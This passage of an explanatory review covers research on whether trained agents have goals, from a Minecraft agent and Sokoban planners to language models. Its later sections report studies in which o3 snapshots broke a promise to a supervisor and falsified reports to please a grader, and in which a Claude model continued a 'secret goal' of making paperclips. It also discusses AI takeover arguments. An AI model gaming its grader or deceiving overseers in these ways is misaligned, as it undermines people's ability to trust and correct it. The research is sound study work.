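The kindness could also survive if ghosts earned no points, since the agent would then have no direct incentive to eat them. But the agent could still lose a trait that the reward neither favors nor penalizes. The early-game model seems to have lost skills that would later have earned reward when the VPT team trained it without a KL penalty. Kindness may also reduce reward indirectly. If sparing a ghost means a one-second detour, VPT's discounting would reduce the value of every later reward by about 2%.

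Researchers could use torches to test a lasting penalty, since the training rewarded making them but not placing them. They would first need to put the early-game model in a dark cave with torches and see whether it places them. If it does, they could repeat the diamond-pickaxe training with a constant penalty and with a fading one, then put both trained agents in the same cave. If the agent with the constant penalty placed more torches, that would show the penalty can preserve a human behaviour that isn't rewarded. They could also put the agent in a cave that was already bright to find out whether it was placing torches for light.

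## Tests and measurements inside the diamond-pickaxe agent

Because the diamond-pickaxe agent's trained network is public, anyone can put the agent in a scene of their own design and record the network's internal activity as it plays. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, did both. In ordinary games they found its play very consistent. It goes to the nearest tree, chops four logs and starts crafting. They then tried some less ordinary scenes:

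| Starting scene | What the agent did | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Enough logs for a crafting table already in the inventory | Usually crafted with them, but twice dropped them and went to find trees | Over 500 |
| An iron pickaxe in the inventory, with a tree and diamond ore in front | Chose the tree once and the ore once | 2 |
| A villager fixed in place under leaves | Punched the villager to death in about 30% of games | Not stated |
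| Two such villagers, equally far to the left and right | Went left or right about equally often, and occasionally ignored both | About 100 |

### Logs and diamonds at the start

Giving the agent logs is a version of the "supply the item" test. The agent usually skipped the chopping and went straight to crafting, so its opening isn't a fixed routine that runs regardless of what it is carrying. Of the four scenes, this is the best evidence that the agent's behaviour depends on having the wood. A habit could still explain it, since seeing logs might be enough to make the agent open its inventory.

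One of the two exceptions came on the first try, before the researchers had started recording. The agent ran around for a bit, opened its inventory, picked up the logs with the cursor, dropped them and went off to find trees. This happened again only after more than 500 further games. If the researchers had stopped after one game, they might have concluded that the agent has to chop a tree before it can craft.

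Jucys and colleagues remark that dropping the logs at least puts the agent back in a familiar situation. But the agent could also have dropped them by moving the cursor wrongly, and an agent that wants wood should look for a tree after losing its logs.

The agent chose the tree in one game and the diamond ore in the other, which is compatible with almost any preference, from choosing the ore 1% of the time to choosing it 99% of the time. Even a strong preference for the tree would be weak evidence that it doesn't pursue diamonds, because the agent could collect both. A diamond earned about 20 times as much reward in training as a log, but if each took three seconds to collect, starting with the tree would lower their combined discounted reward by only about 5%.

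Jucys and colleagues say readers should treat these behavioural experiments as anecdotes, like stories of surprising animal behaviour. That seems right for the diamond ore and the dropped logs, but the usual response to the logs is more informative because it recurred over hundreds of games.

### The villager under the leaves

Villagers are the game's peaceful, computer-controlled inhabitants, and some wear brown. Image-recognition networks often rely on features that merely tend to accompany an object, so Jucys and colleagues suspected that the agent might mistake a brown villager under leaves for a tree. In villages, the agent sometimes attacked one but stopped after the villager ran away. The researchers then replaced the trunk of an oak tree with a villager, keeping the leaves and logs above its head, and placed four invisible blocks around it so it couldn't escape. The agent killed the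 villager with around 20 punches.

The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in an unfamiliar situation. But they also say that the agent mistakes the villager for a tree trunk. If so, its goal may not have changed, just as someone who takes a stranger's identical suitcase from an airport carousel still wants their own.

Several observations fit this kind of mistake. The team made *saliency maps*, which estimate how much a small change to each pixel would affect the network's output. When a tree was far away, its leaves seemed to affect the output more than its trunk did. A picture of the activity in one of the network's visual layers showed no clear boundary between the villager and the tree. A villager that runs away also stops looking like a trunk, which could be why the agent then left it alone.

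The network didn't respond to the villager exactly as it does to a tree, however. With a tree right in front of it, the agent's probability of attacking is often above 99.99% per frame. In a preliminary test, the researchers blocked every attack to which the network gave a probability below 99%. The agent then left the villager alone but still chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, before getting stuck trying to dig down through grass. So the network apparently gave attacking the villager a lower probability. Over the 60 attack actions that a log requires, a probability of 99% per frame gives a $0.99^{60}$, or 55%, chance of completing them all, while 99.99% gives a $0.9999^{60}$, or 99.4%, chance.

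It can also be hard to tell a perceptual error from a different goal. *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization in reinforcement* reports on more than 1,000 agents trained in a simplified game. Their apparent preferences came from detecting the goal object through one colour channel of the image, and repeating the training with different random numbers could change them. If an agent finds its target only by looking for yellow, it will behave the same way whether it wants yellow things or wants the target and recognises it by its colour. Likewise, the Minecraft agent might be seeking wood but recognise it poorly, or it might simply attack upright brown things under leaves.

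The agent's behavior after the mistake could help to separate these explanations. An agent that wants wood should give up when its punches produce no log. In one recorded game, the agent punched the villager for a few seconds, then looked up and chopped the real logs overhead. That could be a correction, but looking up also usually follows breaking the lowest log of a tree. In another game, the agent attacked the villager and then opened its inventory, which was empty. It normally opens the inventory after chopping a tree, so it seems to have gone on to the next step of a routine even though the previous step had failed. Each observation comes from a single game, and a person might also open an inventory just to check.

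A more convincing test would measure how long the agent keeps punching the villager and how long it keeps punching a real trunk that never breaks. If it gave up on both after about the time a log normally takes to break, that would suggest it was watching for a log. Repeating the test with a villager held in place in the open, without leaves, would show how much the resemblance to a tree matters.

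On balance, "perceptual error" describes the case better than "goal misgeneralization". Calling it goal misgeneralization requires showing that the agent competently pursues an unintended goal, and nobody has identified one. The distinction affects the remedy, since better images might prevent a perceptual error but wouldn't correct a bad goal.

Newer work on the same network suggests that the killing depends a lot on chance. *MultiSTEVE-1s* presents 140 versions of VPT, each trained further to follow instructions by the method used for STEVE-1. The versions are similarly capable at ordinary tasks, but in one setting, one of them kills villagers less than 5% of the time and another nearly 50%. Some training runs differed at the start only in the last binary digit of a single weight, yet the resulting agents behaved almost as differently as agents whose starting weights and training data had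 been fully randomised. Because all the versions come from a network that learned from the same players, a purpose taken from those players is a poor explanation for why one agent kills ten times as often as another.

### What the network draws on from the past

When the agent succeeds in making a diamond pickaxe, it takes three to ten minutes, but its detailed memory lasts only seconds. Jucys and colleagues wanted to know how it keeps track of its progress.

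The network first processes each frame with layers that detect visual patterns. A *transformer* then combines information from different frames, using four layers with 16 *attention heads* each. A head decides how much to draw on each remembered frame. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight that it gives to frame $s$ at time $t$ is

$$w_{t,s}=\frac{e^{q_t\cdot k_s}}{\sum_{r} e^{q_t\cdot k_r}},\qquad \text{output}_t=\sum_s w_{t,s}\,v_s.$$

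The network computes the list of numbers $q_t$ from the current frame, and the lists $k_s$ and $v_s$ from frame $s$. The better $k_s$ matches $q_t$, the more $v_s$ contributes to the head's output.

Jucys and colleagues plotted the largest weight that any of the 64 heads gave to each remembered frame during the first 1,000 frames of a game. The last three or four frames always had high weights. So did a few older ones, such as a frame in which a block of dirt had just broken, or one with the message that appears after the agent makes a stone pickaxe. The researchers speculate that the recent frames show what the agent is currently doing, while the older *key frames* show which part of the task it has reached.

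If they are right, the agent has a way to get from one step to the next, but that doesn't mean it keeps the pickaxe as a goal throughout, since a key frame leaves the 128-frame window after 6.4 seconds. Jucys and colleagues compare the agent to Clive Wearing, a musician whose amnesia left him with about seven seconds of memory but who could still play long piano pieces. Each passage can lead to the next without the player remembering how the piece began.

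High weights also don't prove that the network uses a frame for anything important. One head gave high weights to every fourth frame even when the researchers showed the network the same image 1,000 times, so the pattern must come at least partly from the network itself.

The most goal-like pattern is in a last-layer head that the researchers call 3.3. Its output changes in a distinctive way when the agent has finished one step and needs a crafting table for the next. The pattern lasts until the agent has selected the table, jumped, placed the table underneath itself and opened it. It recurs at several points in the game, whenever the agent needs the crafting menu. A signal that lasts through four different actions and ends when they succeed is roughly what one would expect from a brief goal of opening the menu.

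It is also what one would expect from a well-practised sequence of movements. To find out whether the pattern represents the goal or just the movements, researchers could put an open crafting table in front of the agent as the pattern begins. If it represents the goal, the pattern should stop immediately and the agent should start crafting. They could also copy the head's output into the agent at a moment when it doesn't need a table, and see whether the agent gets one out.

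### Taking the memory away

Jucys and colleagues tested whether memory matters by resetting the transformer's stored activity before every frame, so that the agent acted only on the current image. The agent barely managed to run to a tree, took a long time to chop one log, and never crafted anything.

This result shows that the network depends on its memory, but not what it stores there. The memory may hold the agent's current goal, or only simpler information, such as which way the cursor was moving or whether the agent has just opened a menu. The reset also made every frame look like the first of a new game, which never happened in training and may account for part of the effect.

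In a less drastic test, the researchers interrupted the agent's view just once, while it was facing a tree. They replaced 128 consecutive frames, enough to fill the whole memory window, with plain red images. The probability of attacking returned to nearly 100% within a few frames of the picture coming back, but the probabilities of turning the camera took much longer to recover. The agent didn't need to remember the tree, because it was still in view. The test would reveal more if the red frames came just after the agent had left a crafting table to look for stone, when the screen contains fewer clues about what comes next.

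Some information lasts longer than the window. When the researchers inserted one image of the open inventory into an ordinary sequence, it still affected the agent's action probabilities more than 128 frames later. But these late effects were only about 0.1%, so it is doubtful that the network carries a long-term plan this way.

### Switching off parts of the network

*Ablation* means disabling part of a network to see what changes. *Mining the Diamond Miner*, a 2023 study, had found an attention head associated with attacking, but ablating it made little difference to how well the agent played. Jucys and colleagues ablated smaller parts. They recorded 300 frames of the agent approaching and punching the villager, and replayed them to the network. At each frame, they set the attention heads' 8,192 output numbers to zero one at a time and noted the new action probabilities.

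These changes had a noticeable effect only when the agent was uncertain whether to attack, and almost none when the probability of attacking was near 0% or 100%. This might seem to show that many separate factors support a confident action, so removing one makes no difference.

But much of the result may come from how probabilities work. Suppose the network computes a score $z$ for attacking and turns it into a probability with $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Now remove something that contributes 1 to the score:

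| Probability before | Probability after | Change in $\log p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | −0.62 |
| 99.99% | 99.97% | −0.0002 |
| 0.01% | 0.004% | −1.00 |

The same removal looks important in the first row and negligible in the other two. Jucys and colleagues considered this objection and repeated the analysis with log probabilities, which gave nearly the same results. However, $\log p$ also barely changes when $p$ is close to 100%, so the second analysis can't rule out the objection there. When $p$ is close to zero, $\log p$ does change, and the second analysis showed some effect in that range. The change in $z$ would better measure how much a confident attack depends on each part.

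Ablating one number at a time is a poor way to find a goal, because a network could represent "get wood" across hundreds of numbers. Ablating any one of them would then barely change the agent's behavior.

### A maze network that went where researchers pointed it

Researchers have had more success with simpler games. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent trained by reinforcement learning to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards that corner. It was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the length of the path through the maze.

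About halfway through the network, activity is arranged in 128 *channels*, each a grid that corresponds to the layout of the maze. In 11 of them, activity was high where the cheese was. The researchers replaced the activity in these 11 channels with activity from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at a fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

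They could also redirect the agent by raising one number, out of 32,768, at a chosen spot in one channel. The agent would often ignore the real cheese and go to the corresponding part of the maze. This didn't work for every location, and moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representing a goal. They could equally represent where the cheese is, with the rest of the network producing movement towards it. In another experiment, the researchers subtracted the difference that the cheese makes to the network's activity. The agent became less likely to go for the cheese, but it often acted as if it couldn't see any. Adding the difference didn't make the agent seek cheese more, though it should have had some effect if it stood for how much the agent wanted cheese. *Localizing goal misgeneralization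 in a maze-solving policy network* found channels nearer the output that indicate which way to go. When the cheese was outside its usual area, these channels often pointed to the old corner.

Jucys and colleagues tried the same technique on the Minecraft agent. They recorded the activity $h$ of an early transformer layer for an image of a tree and for an image of an empty field, then altered that layer during play:

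$$h' = h + 3\,(h_{\text{tree}}-h_{\text{field}}).$$

The agent kept punching the air even with no trees around. Subtracting the change instead of adding it stopped the agent from punching a tree directly in front of it. A stronger desire for wood should have made the agent look for a tree, so punching the air suggests that the change made the network respond as if a tree were already there. But the intervention was crude and the agent also lost some of its abilities, so it might have been unable to search for a tree regardless of its goal.

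### Plans in Sokoban

The clearest internal evidence of an agent working towards a distant result comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a network that learned the game from rewards alone (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

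They used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activity. For each square, a probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the network had computed something about its future moves that wasn't plain from the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

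The researchers then used what the probes had learned to change those routes. They designed puzzles with a short way and a long way, and altered the network's activity to represent the long one. The agent walked the long way and still solved the puzzle in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered. Random changes of similar size succeeded about 30% of the time. Making the agent push a box the long way worked in 56% to 81% of cases.

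In these tests, the box-pushing agent changed its plan and still got the boxes onto the targets. Reaching the same outcome by a different route is much closer to having a goal than the Minecraft agent's tree-related activity is.

An earlier paper, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), reached a more cautious conclusion. It found strong evidence that such a network uses a plan, but very little evidence that it compares alternatives. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism. The network extends possible routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along the route and erases it. If two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

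Taufeeque and colleagues call this network a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues its own goal through internal reasoning. They also found a small mismatch between how it plans and its reward. The agent lost 0.1 points for every step during training, but the activity that represents a route doesn't reflect the route's length. The agent usually chooses short routes because they are the first to connect a box with a target, and the researchers exploited this to make it take a longer one.

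The same methods may not work as well in Minecraft, where the agent has only a moving first-person view and the place it needs to reach is often out of sight. A Sokoban network gets the whole board as input, and each square has its own location in the network's activations.

Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, is a closer comparison. Agents in it earn rewards for achievements such as gathering wood and making tools. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes an attempt to find goals in a small transformer trained on this game. Probes could predict which item the agent would gather or craft next, but probes given only the agent's input did just as well, because the surroundings and inventory usually made the next step obvious. Using the probes to push the agent towards other goals also failed.

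Changing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the Craftax agent on new rewards, such as one for killing cows, and then transferred only the most changed weights into the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the five million weights was enough for the original to do the new task as well as the retrained copy. The researcher thinks that the agent has goal-specific reflexes that training can strengthen or weaken, and no general ability to reason towards a distant goal. The Minecraft agent may be similar, since its rewards also covered one item at a time, but unlike the Craftax agent it started from imitation.

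### Comparing the stages of training

Jucys and colleagues compare themselves to "a behavioural biology lab with a single rat". They examined one network, which had already been trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning. Even if head 3.3 represents the goal of opening a crafting table, their results can't show whether that goal came from imitating players or from the reward for making tools.

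To find out, researchers could run the same tests on the networks that came before the diamond-pickaxe agent. Baker and colleagues released the foundation model, the early-game model and the diamond-pickaxe agent in the same size, along with an agent trained by reinforcement learning directly from the foundation model. They also released an agent trained by reinforcement learning from the house-building model, but not the house-building model itself in that size. *GROOT* confirms that the three main stages have the same architecture, so researchers can compare them part by part.

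| Where a tendency or representation appears | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| In all three networks, with similar strength | Imitation produced it and reinforcement learning left it alone |
| Weakly in the early-game model, strongly in the diamond-pickaxe agent | Imitation produced it and the rewards strengthened it |
| Only in the diamond-pickaxe agent | Reinforcement learning produced it, perhaps from existing skills |
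| Only in the two earlier networks | Reinforcement learning removed it |

The villager scene would be a simple first test. If one network killed the villager in 30% of games and another in 15%, about 120 games with each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 15 minutes of processor time per game, that is around 30 hours for each network. Comparing rare behaviour, such as dropping the logs, would take thousands of games.

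Comparing the networks' play is harder in later parts of the game, which the foundation model never reaches. But researchers can show every network the same recorded frames and compare the probabilities each gives to possible next actions. This works even if a network can't reach a furnace by itself.

Researchers could also use the contractors' recordings of house-building and diamond-pickaxe attempts to look for players' purposes inside the networks. They could train a probe to predict from a network's activity which task a player had. The files list the player's inventory at every frame, so the researchers could choose moments from the first few minutes when both kinds of player were carrying the same things. As the Craftax result shows, the probe would have to outperform one given only the recent frames. Otherwise, it might just be detecting what is visible on the screen.

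If such a probe worked on the foundation model, the next step would be to use it for steering, as Bush and colleagues did. Researchers could push the early-game model's activity towards "house" and see whether it starts to build, then do the same to the diamond-pickaxe agent. If the direction found in the foundation model still redirected the final agent, the agent would have kept a representation of purpose that it learned from players. If steering worked only before reinforcement learning, the network might have lost the representation or stopped using it to choose actions.

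Snapshots from within each stage would be better still. Bush and colleagues examined their Sokoban agent after every million steps for the first 50 million. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could decode its plans accurately, which is good evidence that it was using those plans. Similar snapshots of the Minecraft agent would show whether a representation of tools appears before the agent has earned any reward for making them.

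The *MultiSTEVE-1s* results are a reason for caution with all of these comparisons. If changing one digit of one weight can change an agent's behaviour so much, a difference between the early-game model and its successor could be an accident of a single training run. Researchers would need to repeat the reinforcement learning several times from the same early-game model, perhaps in shortened form, to see which changes the rewards produce every time.

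## The same question about language models

A language model such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude begins as a predictor of text. During *pretraining*, it processes a vast collection of web pages, books and computer code, and learns to predict each next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. This is behavioural cloning with writers as the demonstrators. The loss has the same form as VPT's:

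$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token that the writer put at position $t$. The VPT team had to estimate which keys its players pressed, but a text already shows nearly everything its writer did.

Pretraining produces a *base model*, the counterpart of VPT's foundation model. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with more imitation, using example conversations, much as the early-game model trained on the openings of Minecraft games. Reinforcement learning often follows, with rewards for outcomes such as a program that passes its tests. These correspond to the rewards for the diamond pickaxe.

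### Where the parallel is weak

| | Minecraft agent | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of the demonstrator's purpose | Mostly the play itself | Writers often state their aims, or describe other people's |
| Detailed memory | 6.4 seconds | Thousands of words, often far more |
| Receiving a goal | Captions had a weak effect | Ordinary instructions often work |
| Being asked about its goals | Impossible | Possible, though the answer may be an imitation |
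| Tasks in reinforcement learning | One list of items | Many kinds of task |
| Knowledge of its own training | None from the videos | Much text describes AI systems and how developers grade them |

Keeping track of people's purposes helps more in predicting text than in predicting Minecraft play. A Minecraft predictor can often predict a player's next action from visible details such as a tree trunk and the crosshair. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a short story that one of Anthropic's base models completed. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, without knowing that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To predict an ending like this, a model has to take some account of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

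A language model's longer memory also helps it keep a goal. An agent with VPT's short memory could easily lose a goal within minutes, but a language model can reread its instructions at every step while they stay in its context. It can still drift. Marks and colleagues cite research in which emotional conversations moved models away from the internal activity associated with being an assistant.

Language models can be asked about their goals, but their answers are of limited help. Claude models have sometimes written as if they were human. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors", and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. In another test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips.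 Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that any of Claude's post-training encouraged this goal, which is a stock example in stories about AI takeover. The model seems to have written what an AI with a secret goal would say in such a text, so its answer is poor evidence of whether it would make paperclips if it had the means.

### Characters with goals

Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that a model trained only to predict text can infer the beliefs and goals of the person who probably wrote it, and use them to predict the next words. This is the reasoning from the house-or-tools example, applied to authors. The model needn't share the goals it infers. In *Simulators*, from the same year, the pseudonymous writer janus distinguished the model from the characters in its output. On this view, the model resembles the physics of a simulated world, and a character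 in that world can have goals that the model lacks.

This distinction matters more for an assistant, which is much the same character in every conversation, than for a base model, whose characters change from one story to the next. Marks and colleagues, who credit Andreas, janus and others for the idea, propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. On this view, the Assistant's goals largely determine how the system behaves. If they are right, a language model can inherit goals from human writers through a character, even if the underlying predictor has no goals.

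The best evidence from language models resembles the proposed sand-and-coal experiment, which would check whether rewarding one activity also strengthens others that serve the same human purpose. Researchers found that training a model to write insecure code also led it to express wishes to harm people. Writing insecure code has no obvious connection to wishing people harm, but malicious people are more likely to do both. The broader change disappeared when the researchers changed the training prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, since writing bad code on request is only weak evidence of a person's character.

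Measurements inside the networks also support this. One study of GPT-4o found a pattern of activity that strongly controlled this broader misbehaviour and was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Another study found that base models already have a direction of activity corresponding to the Assistant, which seems to represent helpful, professional people. So post-training apparently builds on characters the model learned in pretraining. Marks and colleagues caution that researchers may recognise features reused from pretraining more easily than new ones, which would lead them to overestimate the amount of reuse.

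A malicious or helpful character isn't a goal in the sense used for Minecraft, though, because a model could express a wish to harm people without pursuing anything.

### Who has the preference?

Marks and colleagues also tested whether an assistant's preferences affect text that the assistant isn't supposed to be writing. In one example, a user's message assigns a task by coin toss, with heads for a simple dice problem and tails for planning to poison a city's water. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, Claude systematically favoured the result that led to its preferred task, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

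The result of the toss is part of the user's message, so a model that was only predicting text while playing the Assistant should have made heads and tails about equally likely. Post-training had therefore changed more than what the Assistant says. Marks and colleagues offer three explanations: the model itself may have acquired preferences, it may have learned to write stories in which events suit the Assistant, or the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes. Post-training also discourages text about poisoning people, which tails would lead to, and that alone might explain this example. Pairs of harmless tasks, one of which the model prefers, would make a cleaner test.

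Explanations of this kind lie on a spectrum. At one end, the model has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. At the other, it works like an operating system on which the characters run, and only the characters have goals. Marks and colleagues are unsure where current models fall, but they describe an intermediate case in which a developer rewards a model for keeping users talking. The model might learn to switch to whichever character the user finds most engaging. The system as a whole would then steer towards longer conversations, even if none of the characters wanted them. That goal would come from the reward, although the characters came from human text. VPT's reinforcement learning may have linked inherited skills in much the same way.

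### Whether imitated goals would last

Steven Byrnes thinks human-like behaviour in language models has a different basis from human behaviour. Pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. A model trained on rude remarks becomes more likely to produce them, whereas a person who hears a rude remark doesn't automatically repeat it. He thinks people imitate others when they have some motive to, such as admiration. He therefore expects a language model's imitated kindness to lack the motivation that sustains kindness in people, and to erode under reinforcement learning.

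His description of pretraining is accurate, since the loss does reward the model for producing what the writer produced. His contrast with people may be a little too sharp, because the zoo visitors who copied pointless steps show that human imitation can be indiscriminate too. More importantly, how a behaviour originates doesn't determine how it works afterwards. A network that learned by copying could still respond to setbacks and look for other routes, because the people it copied did so.

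Marks and colleagues expect post-training to reuse the characters from pretraining, because adapting an existing character is simpler than building a new agent. They compare this to evolution adapting the vertebrate forelimb into wings and flippers. They grant that reinforcement learning can produce capable agents without any human characters, as it did for Go, and that much longer post-training might do the same inside a language model. Their disagreement with Byrnes is therefore partly about how much a model learns after imitation, because with more of that learning, its goals need not resemble anyone's in the training text as closely.

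The evidence on how much models learn at this stage is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small pretrained models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. They also report their impression, from working with the models, that their account predicted assistants' behaviour about as well at the end of 2025 as before, although post-training grew substantially that year.

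The computer scientists Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter argue that an advanced AI trained purely to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction, because a good imitator does things about as often as the people it imitates would. In many of the contrary arguments, a hidden part of the network acquires its own goal and takes over. Cohen and Hutter find this implausible because training for low prediction loss doesn't reward having such a goal, and a takeover would show up as behaviour that the demonstrators wouldn't have produced.

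Their argument is a reason to doubt that a model has a hidden goal, but the model may still imitate people poorly. Early VPT clones, for example, mostly stood still, perhaps because of a tiny prediction error. The argument also applies more directly to base models than to the assistants people use, because developers have trained those assistants further to achieve certain outcomes.

### Changing what the model reads

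If a base model learns how to behave from text, changing the text should change its behavior. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, which made up about 1% of the total. In these documents, AI systems faced high-stakes decisions, and they behaved badly in one model's training data and well in the other's.

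The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it questions with two possible actions. In one, for example, the model had to choose between making its successor loyal to its developers' goals and making it secretly loyal to the model's own. The researchers had based the synthetic documents on 2,671 of the questions and set aside another 1,503.

| Training text | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, other questions |
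|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The last row matters most because the model improved without any reward, even on questions that had no matching documents, so it hadn't merely memorised answers. The bad examples had a much weaker effect. Choosing at random would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% could mean the model was choosing almost randomly rather than favouring bad behaviour. The rise also didn't appear on the other questions.

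This has no close equivalent in Minecraft. VPT could learn only from what players did, while these models learned from descriptions of what other AI systems do. A model can apparently pick up a tendency because the text attributes it to the kind of system the model is supposed to be.

It is harder to say whether that tendency is a goal. Tice and colleagues say their questions measure how a model predicts an AI assistant would behave. A model could do well on them by learning that assistants pick the responsible-sounding option, without having to pursue anything over several steps. A stronger test would let the model act in a simulated office for an hour and give it chances to reach the same bad outcome by routes the documents don't mention.

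The effect of the good examples persisted through some further training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

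Strangely, the model trained on extra stories about bad AI also behaved better after post-training than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may have learned a clearer concept of bad behaviour, making that behaviour easier to remove in post-training. Some other ways of adding such stories did cause lasting harm. Training a model on examples of a behaviour can thus make it less likely to show that behaviour after further training.

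This post-training included no reinforcement learning on task outcomes. The experiment therefore shows that an imitated tendency can survive both further imitation and training on preferred answers, but it doesn't test the erosion Byrnes predicts.

### Less like people after post-training

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared language models with people directly in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses, and measured the probability that various models gave to each person's actual response. They then compared base models with their post-trained versions.

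Post-training made the predictions worse in almost every comparison. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. The differences are small, but they have grown in newer models. In successive generations of the Qwen family, the effect of instruction training rose from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16, while the base models became better at predicting people.

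Binz and colleagues found that models became less accurate at predicting people's answers after post-training, with the largest losses in tests of language and reasoning. If post-training only made the models' answers more predictable than people's, accuracy shouldn't have fallen, because a model's most likely answer should still match the most common human one. Training a model to reason correctly may remove the mistakes that help it predict people who reason badly.

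This finding fits the idea that later training makes a system less like its demonstrators, but it provides little evidence about the system's goals. A model could get worse at predicting human errors while keeping a human aim, such as getting the answer right. It could also predict people perfectly and use those predictions for something none of them wanted.

Later training can also make a model more human-like. After further training on an earlier set of such experiments, a model called Centaur predicted people better than before, even on new tasks, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. So whether a model becomes more or less human-like depends on what the later training rewards or imitates. In VPT, the KL penalty partly kept the agent close to human play, and the team deliberately weakened it as training went on.

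### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

In reinforcement learning, a *grader* scores the model's work. A model whose goal is to solve the user's problem and one whose goal is a high score behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished these goals by changing what a model believed about the grader. They used four snapshots from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's model o3. The run was meant to increase capability and included no safety training.

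The researchers taught the model each belief by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one test of coding style, half the documents said that the grader preferred a compact way of building lists, and the other half said that users preferred an explicit loop. They trained a second copy of the model on documents with the preferences reversed. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. The documents never showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the model couldn't imitate an example.

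The opposing preferences are essential. In preliminary tests with only one preference, models tended to assume that everyone else shared it. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership, for instance, read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. By setting the grader against someone else, the researchers could measure whose side the model took. Their score is

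$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Here $p$ is how often the model uses a style when it believes that the grader wants that style and the other party doesn't, and $q$ is how often it uses the same style when it believes the reverse. The log-odds, or *logit*, scale keeps differences near 0% and 100% from looking too small. A positive score means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's.

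The design resembles the rat experiments. Like a contingency test, it changes which action earns the outcome without changing the outcome's appeal. As in Adams and Dickinson's experiment, the subject learns the new fact outside the setting where it has to act, so it must combine two things it learned separately. A model that wrote loops out of fixed habit would keep writing them regardless of what the grader now prefers.

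On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader over the run. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two. The model's choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

A harder test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. One version of the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other version reversed this.

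| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

On the logit scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The 87% is close to how often the late snapshot broke its promise before reading any of the documents, so the documents didn't make an honest model dishonest. The rate fell strikingly, to 9%, when the model believed that honesty would score well, even though its developers supposedly wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

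Under the definition used for the Minecraft agent, this is good evidence that the late snapshot had a goal of satisfying the grader, at least in tasks like these. It is stronger evidence of a goal than researchers have found in the diamond-pickaxe agent, whose responses to a full inventory or a nearby tree could still be habits. Højmark and colleagues also cite tests on a newer model, Claude Fable 5, which changed its behaviour and earned less reward in training when researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader.

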